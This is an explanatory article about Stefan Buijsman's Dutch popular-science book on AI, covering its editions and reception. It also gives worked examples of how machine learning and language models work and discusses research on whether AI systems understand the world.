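# Stefan Buijsman's popular book on what AI can and cannot do

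## What is the book, and does it exist in English?

*AI: Alsmaar intelligenter* is a popular-science book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the Dutch philosopher Stefan Buijsman. It came out in Dutch in June 2020, and a German translation, *Ada und die Algorithmen*, followed in 2021. Buijsman wrote it to explain to lay readers how AI programs work, where readers already encounter them and how limited the programs are. The book is sometimes called "Ada's Legacy" in English, but that is the title of a different book. There is no sign of a published English edition of Buijsman's book.

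The Dutch title means "ever more intelligent", and its initials again spell AI. In an interview with TU Delft, the Dutch technical university where he works, Buijsman defined AI broadly as "algorithms that attempt to imitate human intelligence". An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow. Under such a broad definition, even a cash machine could once pass for AI, although it only follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. In machine learning, developers make a program by adjusting it to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units, and training sets the strengths of the links, called weights. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer and act.

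Buijsman's book came out almost two and a half years before ChatGPT, which was most people's first encounter with a large language model. Aarhus University dates ChatGPT's launch to November 2022. The blurb on *Stefan Buijsman*, a page on the bookseller Bookbot's site, gives an idea of what AI meant to a general reader when the book came out: face recognition, self-driving cars, fake news written by algorithms, Tinder matches, deepfakes and job interviews with a computer program. The only chatbot it mentions dates from the 1960s.

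### The author

Buijsman, born in Leiden in 1995, began studying astronomy and computer science at the university there when he was fifteen. He dropped astronomy because, as he told TU Delft, he lacked the patience to repeat the same experiment twenty times. He finished a bachelor's degree in computer science, and had taken so many philosophy courses on an honours programme that he could go straight into the master's, which he completed at eighteen. He then earned a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics at Stockholm University at 20, in eighteen months instead of the usual four years. Recruitment Tech (2020), a Dutch trade site for recruiters, called him the youngest person ever to earn a doctorate in Sweden. His Dutch publisher, De Bezige Bij, describes him more cautiously in *Stefan Buijsman* as "one of the youngest ever PhDs".

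He stayed in Sweden as a postdoctoral researcher at Stockholm University and the Institute for Futures Studies, and worked with psychologists on how children learn to count. He also began to write for the public. *Het Rekenrijk* (2018), written with Govrien Oldenburger, is a children's adventure about mathematics, and *Plussen en minnen* (2018) explains the role of mathematics in everyday life to adults. The AI book was his third. He wrote it as a philosopher of mathematics with a computer science degree, before AI became his research field.

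Buijsman describes the book in his TU Delft staff profile, *Dr. S.N.R. (Stefan) Buijsman*, as being about AI "and its links to philosophy", and writes that his research focus switched to the philosophy of AI "from there". In the interview, he also explains that after some years it had begun to bother him that his work on mathematics was so fundamental, and he wanted to do research that directly affected people and society. He moved to Delft in May 2021, eleven months after the book came out.

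There he co-founded the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which translates ethical values into design requirements that engineers and regulators can use. His own research is mostly on explainability, or how to show people why an algorithm gave the result it did. He told Delta, the university's magazine, about a project with the Erasmus Medical Center, where half the intensive care rooms stood empty for lack of staff to supervise them. The project studies whether AI could responsibly help the same number of staff care for more patients. His book came too early to cover ChatGPT, but his staff profile lists a 2024 paper, with five co-authors, that assesses ChatGPT's answers in natural science and engineering. *Pioneering Philosopher in AI Ethics and Mathematics*, a page on the online course site RiseUpp, lists his current posts as associate professor and managing director of the ethics centre.

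### The Dutch, German and Danish editions

Delta dates the original to 2019, but Recruitment Tech gives June 2020, which is the better date. Recruitment Tech called this Buijsman's latest book when it announced him as a speaker in autumn 2020, whereas Delta's date comes from a one-line note under an interview from about 2023. The Dutch subtitle, *een kijkje achter de beeldschermen*, means "a peek behind the screens".

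The German edition of Buijsman's book has a new title and subtitle, *Ada und die Algorithmen: Wahre Geschichten aus der Welt der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Ada and the Algorithms: True Stories from the World of Artificial Intelligence"). Bärbel Jänicke translated it from the Dutch, and C.H. Beck published it. Its introduction and six chapters run to just over 200 pages and go from the inside of a computer to AI in the society of the future. Some 25 pages of references follow, a lot for a popular book of this size.

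A Danish translation probably exists, but its title and publisher are unknown. DutchCulture's *Stefan Buijsman*, a list of the author's activities abroad kept by a Dutch body for international cultural cooperation, includes two translations of the AI book, one in Munich in 2021 and one in Frederiksberg, a municipality surrounded by Copenhagen, in 2022. The first entry fits the German edition, since C.H. Beck is based in Munich. The second gives only the Dutch title and no publisher, and no other source confirms it.

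### The missing English edition

Buijsman's own profile, which he wrote in English, is the best evidence that the book never came out in English. He lists publications up to 2024 there but names the book only "under the Dutch title 'Alsmaar Intelligenter'". He would surely have mentioned an English edition if there were one. The list of books under the TU Delft interview gives English titles for both mathematics books but none for this one. Delta, writing for English readers, marked the book "Dutch only". That overlooks the German translation, but the magazine would have been much less likely to miss an English one.

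Four book-trade listings show no English edition of the book. Bookbot lists two of Buijsman's books, *Ada und die Algorithmen* in German and *Pluses and Minuses*, the English translation of *Plussen en minnen*. His Australian publisher Text Publishing's *Stefan Buijsman* and the British bookseller LoveReading's *Books By Stefan Buijsman* list only *Pluses and Minuses*. De Bezige Bij also lists only that book on its page offering English material to foreign publishers.

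Some of these sources are weak evidence that no English edition exists. The author notes at De Bezige Bij, Text Publishing and LoveReading still describe Buijsman as a postdoctoral researcher in the philosophy of mathematics, so they date from before his move to Delft and perhaps from before the AI book. DutchCulture records no English translation of the AI book, but it also omits the English translation of his mathematics book, *Pluses and Minuses*, which does exist. De Bezige Bij lists fifteen foreign publishers that bought the rights to *Pluses and Minuses*, including Penguin in the United States, Weidenfeld & Nicolson in Britain and Text in Australia and New Zealand. Buijsman therefore already had three English-language publishers, but there is no sign that any of them took the AI book. A small or very recent edition could still be missing from all these lists.

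*Ada's Legacy: Cultures of Computing from the Victorian to the Digital Age* (Hammerman and Russell, 2016) is a different book, published four years before Buijsman's. It collects writing on the English mathematician Ada Lovelace's influence on fields that range from mathematics and programming to art, gender studies, literature and steampunk, a style of science fiction built around Victorian machinery. It is the seventh volume of ACM Books, a series for computing professionals and scholars. It is unclear how its title came to be attached to Buijsman's book, but perhaps it was only because both titles contain "Ada". The German title of Buijsman's book literally translates as "Ada and the Algorithms".

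Books are sometimes listed under titles that no publisher used. Bookbot's German blurb calls this one "AI: Immer intelligenter", a literal translation of the Dutch title that isn't on the German title page. TU Delft translates *Het Rekenrijk* as *The Counting Kingdom*, while De Bezige Bij translates it as *The Kingdom of Sums*, so at least one of those looks like a translator's wording rather than a published title. An English title for a Dutch book is therefore weak evidence that the book can be bought in English.

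### The Ada of the German title

The name Ada does not appear in the Dutch title, the German subtitle or the six chapter headings, and the blurb does not explain it. It almost certainly refers to Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), the one Ada a reader would expect to see next to the word "algorithms", though confirming this would take a passage from the book itself.

Lovelace moved in the scientific society of Victorian London and became fascinated by Charles Babbage's calculating machines. The most ambitious, the Analytical Engine, was a design for a mechanical computer that Babbage never built. In 1843 she published a paper about it that contains a table of mathematical formulae. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Ada Lovelace* says the table is "sometimes called the 'first programme'". The University of Göttingen's *Ada Lovelace*, a library record for a volume on her and her successors, credits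 her outright with the first program in the world.

Lovelace's ideas about what such a machine might do are closer to Buijsman's subject than the table is. *Mathematisches Genie*, a German review of Vera Weidenbach's book on Lovelace, points to passages where she described machines that could work with symbols, music or language as well as numbers. Two of Buijsman's six chapters are about language and creativity, so the German title suits the book.

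### Reviews, sales and prizes

Little evidence of the book's reception has been found, with no reviews in Dutch, German or Danish newspapers and no sales figures. The praise that has been found comes from sources with some tie to Buijsman. Delta, his own university's magazine, called the book "very clear and accessible" in a profile of him. The site Recruitment Tech also found it very accessible, but was using it to sell tickets to an online event on 19 November 2020, which Buijsman was to close with a talk named after the book. Everyone who registered by 1 November received the e-book free, and the organisers raffled off about ten printed copies.

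Recruitment Tech's verdict on the book and Bookbot's blurb probably both come from the publisher's description. Recruitment Tech wrote that Buijsman takes the reader "in a very accessible way" past all the advantages and pitfalls of AI, and that the technology's promises and dangers depend entirely on its users. Bookbot's blurb has the same two statements in nearly the same words, except that the promises and dangers depend "on us". Recruitment Tech adapted the text for its readers by adding that recruiters, too, are users.

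The only evidence of readers' opinions is a Bookbot score of 4.3 for the German edition, presumably out of five. *Pluses and Minuses* has a score of 3.4 there, but Bookbot does not show how many people voted, so the difference may mean nothing.

There is no record of a prize for the book. Buijsman's staff profile lists two awards, a best-paper award at a 2022 conference on human computation and a 2024 award for open education. In 2022 DutchCulture counted no international awards for him. About two years after he joined TU Delft, the university nominated him for New Scientist magazine's annual prize for a promising young scientist in the Netherlands or Belgium. He was one of fifteen candidates. The prize rewards both research and public outreach, so the book may have helped him.

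Nothing supports calling the AI book a bestseller. The documented success is that of his mathematics book, *Plussen en minnen*. A second Recruitment Tech article, about the talk itself, calls it his international breakthrough and says the rights were sold in more than 20 countries. RiseUpp likewise says that one of his three popular books has appeared in over 20 countries. The AI book has two known translations, one of them known only from DutchCulture's list.

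## How does the book explain machine learning to lay readers?

Buijsman starts with the computer itself and spends 44 pages on hardware and older AI before he reaches neural networks. The table of contents of Buijsman's German edition gives this order:

| Part | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | | 12 |
| 1 | What is under the bonnet of a computer | 22 |
| 2 | AI's past as "laborious search" | 22 |
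| 3 | Neural networks and images | 38 |
| 4 | Neural networks and language | 44 |
| 5 | "Creativity from a chip" | 34 |
| 6 | AI in present and future society | 26 |

Chapter 3, "Neuronale Netze in Bildern", is probably about neural networks and images, since chapter 4 pairs neural networks with language, but the German title could also mean "neural networks explained in pictures". The two chapters fill 82 of the book's 198 pages. Language gets more space than any other topic, which was a good choice given the later rise of ChatGPT.

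Before his talk in November 2020, Buijsman told Recruitment Tech that he wanted everyone to understand what they were dealing with, and that improving a work process with AI doesn't take very difficult mathematics. Most of the known examples are the everyday ones in the blurb on Bookbot. The blurb also mentions computers that made aircraft crash in the 1990s, but doesn't identify the aircraft. Other examples come from the talk and later interviews, and may not be in the book. The sums and simplified examples that follow are standard illustrations, not Buijsman's.

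### Hardware and search

The title of chapter 1 lists gearwheels, electric current and particles of light, each of which engineers can use to build a calculating machine. A gearwheel with ten teeth can count to ten and then push the next wheel on by one. An electronic chip does the same addition with switches that are on or off, and an optical one with light. This is a sensible place to start, because a neural network is also only arithmetic. Despite its name, it runs on ordinary chips and needs no brain-like device.

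Chapter 2 covers search. In a classic game program, programmers supply the rules and a formula for scoring positions, and the computer tries out sequences of moves. If the player to move always has 30 legal moves, there are 30 possible positions after one move, 900 after two and 30⁴ = 810,000 after four. The program scores all 810,000 and works backwards, keeping the lowest score among the available moves at each of the opponent's turns and the highest at each of its own. It then plays whichever of its 30 current moves has the highest score.

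Looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 positions, and looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. Programmers reduce the work by having the program skip moves that cannot change its choice. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other 29. In the ideal case this cuts the 810,000 positions to 1,799, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by fast search.

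Search needs a list of legal moves and a way to score the results. Nobody has managed to write equally clear rules for which combinations of pixels make up a dog, so for such tasks developers turned to programs that learn from examples.

*There's no I in AI* (2024), a page from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, uses a simple game to explain the difference between hand-written rules and machine learning. A programmer can write the rules for good play, or the program can keep a weight for each link between one board position and the next. After every game, it adds 1 to the weight of each link the winner took and subtracts 1 from each link the loser took. A draw leaves the weights unchanged. After very many games, the program plays against a human by always choosing the move with the highest weight.

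A winner's blunders also gain a point under this rule, but over thousands of games they appear in more losses than wins, so their weights fall. The rule can overrate moves that the program has tried often. A mediocre move with 520 wins and 480 losses gets a weight of 40, while a move that won all 30 of its games gets only 30. Practical systems correct for this.

CWI also lists the strengths and weaknesses of each method. Programmers can only encode what they know, but they can work out why their program made a decision. A learning program may find something completely new, but it can't explain its choice. Both kinds of program can contain hidden bias.

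### From one weight to a picture of a dog

A neural network changes its weights by fractions instead of whole points. Take a single unit with two inputs, 1 and 0.5, and weights of 0.4 and −0.2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3

Suppose the correct output is 1. The error is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The training program changes each weight by the error times the input times a small number called the learning rate, here 0.1:

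- First weight: 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.47
- Second weight: −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.165

With the new weights, the output is 0.47 − 0.0825 = 0.3875, a little closer to 1. The second weight moved half as far because its input was half as large and so had less effect on the output. The rule comes from calculus and changes the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

Each further update on this example removes an eighth of the remaining error, so after 32 updates the output is within 0.01 of the target. A higher learning rate can be faster, but at a rate of 2, every step would overshoot the target and make the error 1.5 times as large. Real training also uses many examples that pull the weights in different directions, so the final weights are a compromise between them.

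One such unit cannot recognise a dog, so developers arrange units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Between layers, the network applies a simple operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without that step, any stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer. Training uses a procedure called backpropagation, which starts from the error at the end and calculates, layer by layer, how much a small change in each weight would change that error.

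A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels enters the network as 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel. In the type of network that dominated image recognition when the book came out, the first layer consists of small filters that slide across the picture. Each filter multiplies the brightness values it covers by a set of weights and adds up the results. One filter might cover three by three pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a patch of even brightness, the sum is zero. Where a dark area with brightness 0.1 on the left meets a bright one at 0.9 on the right, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, which indicates a vertical edge.

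Later layers combine edges into curves and textures, and these into larger shapes such as ears and muzzles. These filters result from the same kind of weight update, repeated over a vast number of labelled pictures, so nobody has to write them by hand. The last layer produces a score for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for fox become about 67%, 24% and 9%.

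Buijsman explains the same process without numbers in TU Delft's *Algorithms can you trust them or not*, an interview given after his move to Delft. He says that a computer shown a million pictures of dogs starts to recognise dogs to a certain extent, but may fail on a new breed. Recruitment Tech's report of his 2020 talk has a more dangerous example, videos in which a Tesla on autopilot drives straight into a truck lying on its side. The arithmetic makes such an error understandable, because a truck on its side produces a different arrangement of edges and shapes, and if the training data contained hardly any such trucks, no update has linked that arrangement to the label.

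The arithmetic also shows why a network's decisions are hard to explain. Anyone can inspect the weights 0.47 and −0.165, but they don't mean anything on their own, and a real network has millions or billions of weights. Buijsman told TU Delft that a person who asks why an algorithm rejected a job applicant gets "a mass of calculations".

### Predicting the next word

Chapter 4 is titled "Predictable Conversations". The 1960s chatbot in the blurb is probably the one Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created in 1966. The Guardian (2023) calls it the first chatbot. It played a psychotherapist, and users typed to it on an electric typewriter connected to a large computer. When one user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program sent back her sentence with "my" changed to "your" and "me" to "you". It followed rules Weizenbaum had written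 for finding keywords and rearranging sentences, and did not learn from examples.

A program can also get its sentences from training data, by counting which word follows which. Suppose the data consist of four sentences: "the dog barked", "the dog barked" again, "a dog slept" and "the cat slept". The counts are:

| Current word | dog next | cat next | barked next | slept next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
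| the | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "dog", the program predicts "barked" with a probability of two thirds and "slept" with one third. It gives "barked" zero probability after "cat", and it can't predict anything after "puppy", which did not appear in its training text. It also bases each prediction on the current word alone. Counting longer sequences helps, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five words, and even an enormous library contains almost none of them.

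A neural network deals with both problems. It represents each word as a list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the other weights. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. If "puppy" and "dog" both appear near "leash" and "tail", the network can give "barked" a high probability after "puppy" even if that pair never occurred in the training data. It can also take many earlier words into account, so it can predict "were" rather than "was" after "the dogs that chased the cat".

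Training needs no human labels, because the text contains the right answer. Developers hide the next word, let the network assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and adjust the weights to make the actual next word more likely. In practice, modern models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In 2020, many news-writing programs filled sentence templates with sports scores or company results instead of predicting words. In the Delft interview, Buijsman said that computers could write text indistinguishable from a journalist's, but mainly factual pieces. That fits template programs well, though he did not say whether he meant those or programs that predict words.

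### Making new text and images

A prediction program can write if it chooses a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. With the word table, a program that always chooses the most likely word writes "the dog barked" every time. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, it also writes "the dog slept" and "a dog barked". These two sentences make up a third of its output, though neither was in the training data. The debate about creativity includes the question of whether such recombination counts as original.

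Developers can control how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the most likely word has a probability of 67%. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 87%, and the text becomes more predictable.

In 2020, the best-known method for generating images used two networks. One turned random numbers into pictures, and the other learned to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. Training adjusted the first network's weights whenever the second identified a fake, and the second network's weights whenever it made a mistake. After long training, the generated faces could fool people too. Deepfakes, one of the examples in the blurb, often used another technique. Developers trained one shared network to compress pictures of two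 people's faces, and a separate network for each person to rebuild them. They then fed the first person's compressed expression into the second person's rebuilding network, which put the second person's face on the first person's performance.

Image generators have since largely moved to diffusion. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network to predict the noise. If a pixel had brightness 0.8 and the noise lowered it to 0.5, the network should predict −0.3, and subtracting that restores the original. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Training on captioned images lets users steer the result with a description. In June 2020, the month the book came out, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed that diffusion could produce high-quality images, so Buijsman could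 hardly have covered it.

Chapter 6 moves from the technical material to society. Buijsman kept this order after he joined TU Delft. The university's *InDetail*, a notice for one of his appearances, describes a progression from how algorithms work to how society uses them.

### What a reader of 2020 would not have learned

Other introductions for non-specialists suggest what the book would need today. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the German civic-education body politische-bildung.nrw, covers much the same ground as Buijsman's book, including history, a look inside the computer, search and neural networks. It also has two pages on generative systems and "the triumph of the transformers". Wiggers's (2025) Dutch lecture on generative AI, *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie*, has separate sections on reasoning and tool use.

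Today's large language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Buijsman could therefore have described it, but not what it would do at today's scale. Its main component, attention, calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. In "the dog chased the cat because it", the scores for "it" might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "chased". The softmax function turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network mixes information from the words in those proportions. It does this many times in parallel in each of many layers. Modern chips are well suited to parallel calculations, which makes training on huge amounts of text practical.

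At the end of May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A reader who knew only the dog pictures would have expected it to need more training.

Predicting text does not by itself make a helpful assistant, since a likely continuation of a question may be another question. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT further on human feedback. People wrote example answers and ranked the program's answers, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. If this network scores one answer 2 and another 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. The developers adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which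 a program tries something and a reward determines how its weights change.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so the reward does not have to come from people's opinions. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gets it right three times. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is 0.3. Training then makes the words in the correct attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.7 by which they exceed the average, and the words in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the 0.3 by which they fall below it. This method is a refined version of the one in CWI's game program, with words in place of moves.

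Such training has made models much better at working step by step. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. It predicts each new line from the text so far, including the lines it has already written, so it can use its own intermediate results. It can also try one approach, find a mistake and switch to another, which somewhat resembles the search in Buijsman's second chapter. But the model's training determines which paths it tries, rather than a programmer's list of legal moves.

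An agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out actions. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open a web page or run a program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model predicts what to do next. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again, for hundreds of steps.

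In the interview with TU Delft, Buijsman said that all computers do is "look for patterns in huge amounts of data". That is still a good short description of how developers train an image classifier, and of the first stage of training a large language model. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the program produces much of its own data and the reward depends on what works, not on what people have written. This was already true in 2020, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at chess three years earlier by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

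Reinforcement learning also finds patterns, in the sense that it learns which attempts succeed, but "finding patterns" in so broad a sense no longer tells a lay reader what a system can't do. The phrase also describes only how a program gets its weights. An agent that finds the fault in a piece of code uses patterns from its training, but it also gets new information by running the code, and neither the fault nor the repair has to have been in the training data. The phrase doesn't settle whether any of this amounts to understanding.

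## Does AI understand the world and what people mean?

Buijsman's criticism of AI's understanding became stronger over time. In his talk on 19 November 2020, he said that AI has trouble understanding what people say and how the world around them works. Recruitment Tech quotes him as adding that this shows in photos and in computer-written texts. After his move to Delft, he told TU Delft that people have "a kind of general understanding of how the world works" and that computers are "totally lacking" in it. He said that computers also lack social and cultural context and don't make moral assessments as people do.

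"Totally lacking" could mean that computers understand nothing, or only that any understanding they have isn't general. One clear case of understanding would refute the first claim. The second is much harder to refute, because a system would have to cope with nearly everything people cope with.

### From patterns to understanding

Written out in steps, Buijsman's argument is:

1. Understanding the world means having a general grasp of how it works.
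2. Computers only look for patterns in data.
3. Looking for patterns cannot produce a general grasp of how the world works.
4. Therefore computers do not understand the world.

Buijsman's conclusion depends on a premise he never states, that looking for patterns cannot produce a general grasp. An example shows why this premise is doubtful. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. If developers train a network on half of these sums and it merely stores them, it will fail on most of the rest. A network that gets the rest right has learned something that works like addition, though it too has only found patterns in the same data. Knowing that a system only finds patterns therefore doesn't tell us whether it understands, and one has to test which patterns it has found.

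The best-known defence of Buijsman's conclusion is the "Chinese room", a thought experiment the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers are perfect, yet he doesn't understand a word, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Testing a machine's answers can't settle this dispute, because Searle's argument already assumes they are perfect.

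The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a version of this thought experiment with more testable consequences in July 2020, a month after Buijsman's book came out. In it, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to answer in one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which links words to things and intentions outside the text.

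Functionalists disagree. They think understanding a subject means being able to draw consequences, answer new questions and correct mistakes, whatever the system is made of and however it learned. People who have seen bears wrote the training text, so it contains a lot of information about how bears and sticks behave. Most people alive today know the Vietnam War only through words and pictures, and nobody concludes that they can't understand it. Bender and Koller could answer that those people have felt pain and fear themselves and can connect the words to those feelings.

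Language models now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the octopus thought experiment is poor at predicting what they can do. It may still be right that they don't understand meaning, if meaning requires contact with the world or an intention to communicate. But Buijsman's claim was about whether AI grasps how the world works, and he supported it with examples of AI's mistakes. This is close to the functionalist sense of understanding, which makes his claim testable.

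Mistakes that no person would make are weaker evidence against AI understanding than they seem. People see two equal lines as unequal when one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. A program that counts pixels doesn't make this mistake, but nobody concludes that people don't understand length. A strange error shows that a system relies on different cues from people and that those cues failed. Many such errors across many subjects would be good evidence that a system's understanding isn't general, but they wouldn't show that it has none.

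### The tweet, the photograph and the job interview

Buijsman gave TU Delft three examples of AI missing context. It is hard for a computer to decide whether a tweet is racist, because so much depends on context. Facebook's ban on nudity led to the removal of the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Some personnel departments use neural networks that turn an applicant's voice, facial expressions and choice of words into an employability score, without allowing for cultural differences in behaviour.

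The tweet is the best of the three. Whether a word is an insult, a quotation or a joke among friends depends on who wrote it and to whom. But a program that receives only the tweet doesn't have that information, and a person shown only the tweet would often be unsure too. Current language models can read the whole conversation and explain why a remark is ironic or a coded insult. People also disagree about which tweets are racist, so there is often no agreed answer to score a program against.

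The photograph is a poor example of a machine's failure to understand. When its removal caused a scandal in Norway in 2016, Facebook at first defended the decision. The company acknowledged that the picture was iconic but said it was hard to allow one photograph of a naked child and forbid others. It reversed the decision only after protests, including from the Norwegian prime minister. The people at Facebook knew about the Vietnam War and still applied the rule, so the rule was at least as much to blame as any algorithm.

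Hiring software that analyses faces has a different fault. A face may reveal very little about how well someone will do a job, and if so, even a machine that understood human culture perfectly couldn't predict job performance from it. HireVue, a well-known American seller of such software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Buijsman was right to be unimpressed, but the example is better evidence of what employers were willing to buy than of whether AI can understand people.

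### The Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, the knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use without being told. The test-taker reads pairs of similar sentences and must say what a pronoun refers to in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

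*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's design blocks shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it would score about 50% on average, the same as guessing, while people should get close to 100%. The test also excludes pairs that a program could solve from word associations. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", for example, a program could choose "racecar" because the word often occurs with "fast".

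For years the test seemed to support a view like Buijsman's. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, when a system scored 57.1% on 285 questions. Random guessing would do that well only about once in a hundred attempts, but it is still a poor score. Scores then rose very quickly. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a program reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 questions in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% in November, seven months before Buijsman's book came out.

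GPT-3 scored about 88% in May 2020 without special training on such puzzles, but OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in the model's training text. Researchers had by then built WinoGrande, a harder collection of about 44,000 similar problems. People scored 94% on it, and the best program of 2019 scored 79%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Leading developers have since largely stopped reporting scores on either test, because the tests no longer distinguish well between strong models.

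Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped create the test, don't think the high scores show common sense. They quote a February 2011 email to Davis in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding, and they conclude that he was right. It also proved hard to check whether a given pair ruled out word associations, since that depends on which collection of texts one searches.

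The test's creators weren't necessarily moving the goalposts, because a failure was always more informative than a pass. A system with human common sense would pass, so the failures of 2016 were good evidence that those systems lacked it. But a system could also pass without common sense, by some route the designers hadn't thought of. By the time Buijsman published his claim, the schemas no longer supported it, but the 2019 scores didn't refute it.

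### Looking for a model of the world inside the network

Other researchers look inside the network. Any testable meaning of "understanding how the world works" should include a world model, which is an internal representation of the situation behind the data, used by the network to make predictions. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes the standard example, a network trained only on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the numbers inside the network with more than 99% accuracy. Others found that a simple formula can read places and dates from the internal representations of the language model Llama-2.

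In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can build such a model on the spot. They placed fruits at random on a grid, for instance 16 fruits on four rows of four. Without seeing the grid, the language model reads a list of 48 to 80 fruits from a random walk in which each step goes to a neighbouring square. It then gets a few pairs such as "lime" and "fig", where the second fruit lies two squares to the right of the first, and has to complete a new pair. To do this reliably, it needs to work out the map from the walk.

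The researchers used a probe to look for the map. The probe is a small formula that they trained to turn the network's internal numbers for each fruit into coordinates. It predicts that two fruits are neighbours if their coordinates are close together. For example, if the formula subtracts the squared distance from 2 and converts the result into a probability, fruits one unit apart get a 73% probability of being neighbours, and fruits two units apart get 12%. The probe identified neighbours much better than chance with real data from inside the model, but no better than a coin toss with random numbers.

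A map inside the network might still play no part in its answers. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reported in February 2026 that such maps are "largely inert", and that models mostly failed at the task. Matsutani and colleagues improved the results by putting up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, each with the fruits in different places so that the model couldn't copy the answer. Nine models from seven families then did better. The researchers tested three of them on 300 questions for each of five grid layouts, and found that these models kept improving with more examples, though by gradually smaller amounts. The probe found the map equally easily with and without the examples, so the models improved by making more use of the map they already had rather than by building a better one.

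The researchers checked this by erasing the map from the models' internal numbers. This damaged the predictions more than erasing a random part of the same size, which is direct evidence that the models used the map. The difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. However, the researchers compared the map only with random parts, so erasing some other useful information might have done as much damage. The map also covered a very small world, a grid of fruit.

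In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found no such model in a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits. They simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws, recorded the positions in sequences of 1,000 observations, and trained the transformer to predict the next positions. It did this accurately even for solar systems it hadn't seen. In that respect it resembled Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits in the early 17th century but could not explain it.

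To test whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravity, the researchers trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on each planet. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. A network that had learned this relationship from the orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces. This network predicted them badly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the solar systems in the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data.

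Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should treat those sequences alike. The researchers randomly labeled every board 0 or 1, trained the network on a few of them, and checked its predictions for the rest. They repeated this with many sets of labels. Two sequences that lead to the same board score 0.9 if they get the same prediction in 90 of 100 rounds. A network that always answered 0 would score a perfect 1, so the researchers also measured how often the network gave different boards different predictions. The networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is all they needed for the prediction task, rather than by the full position.

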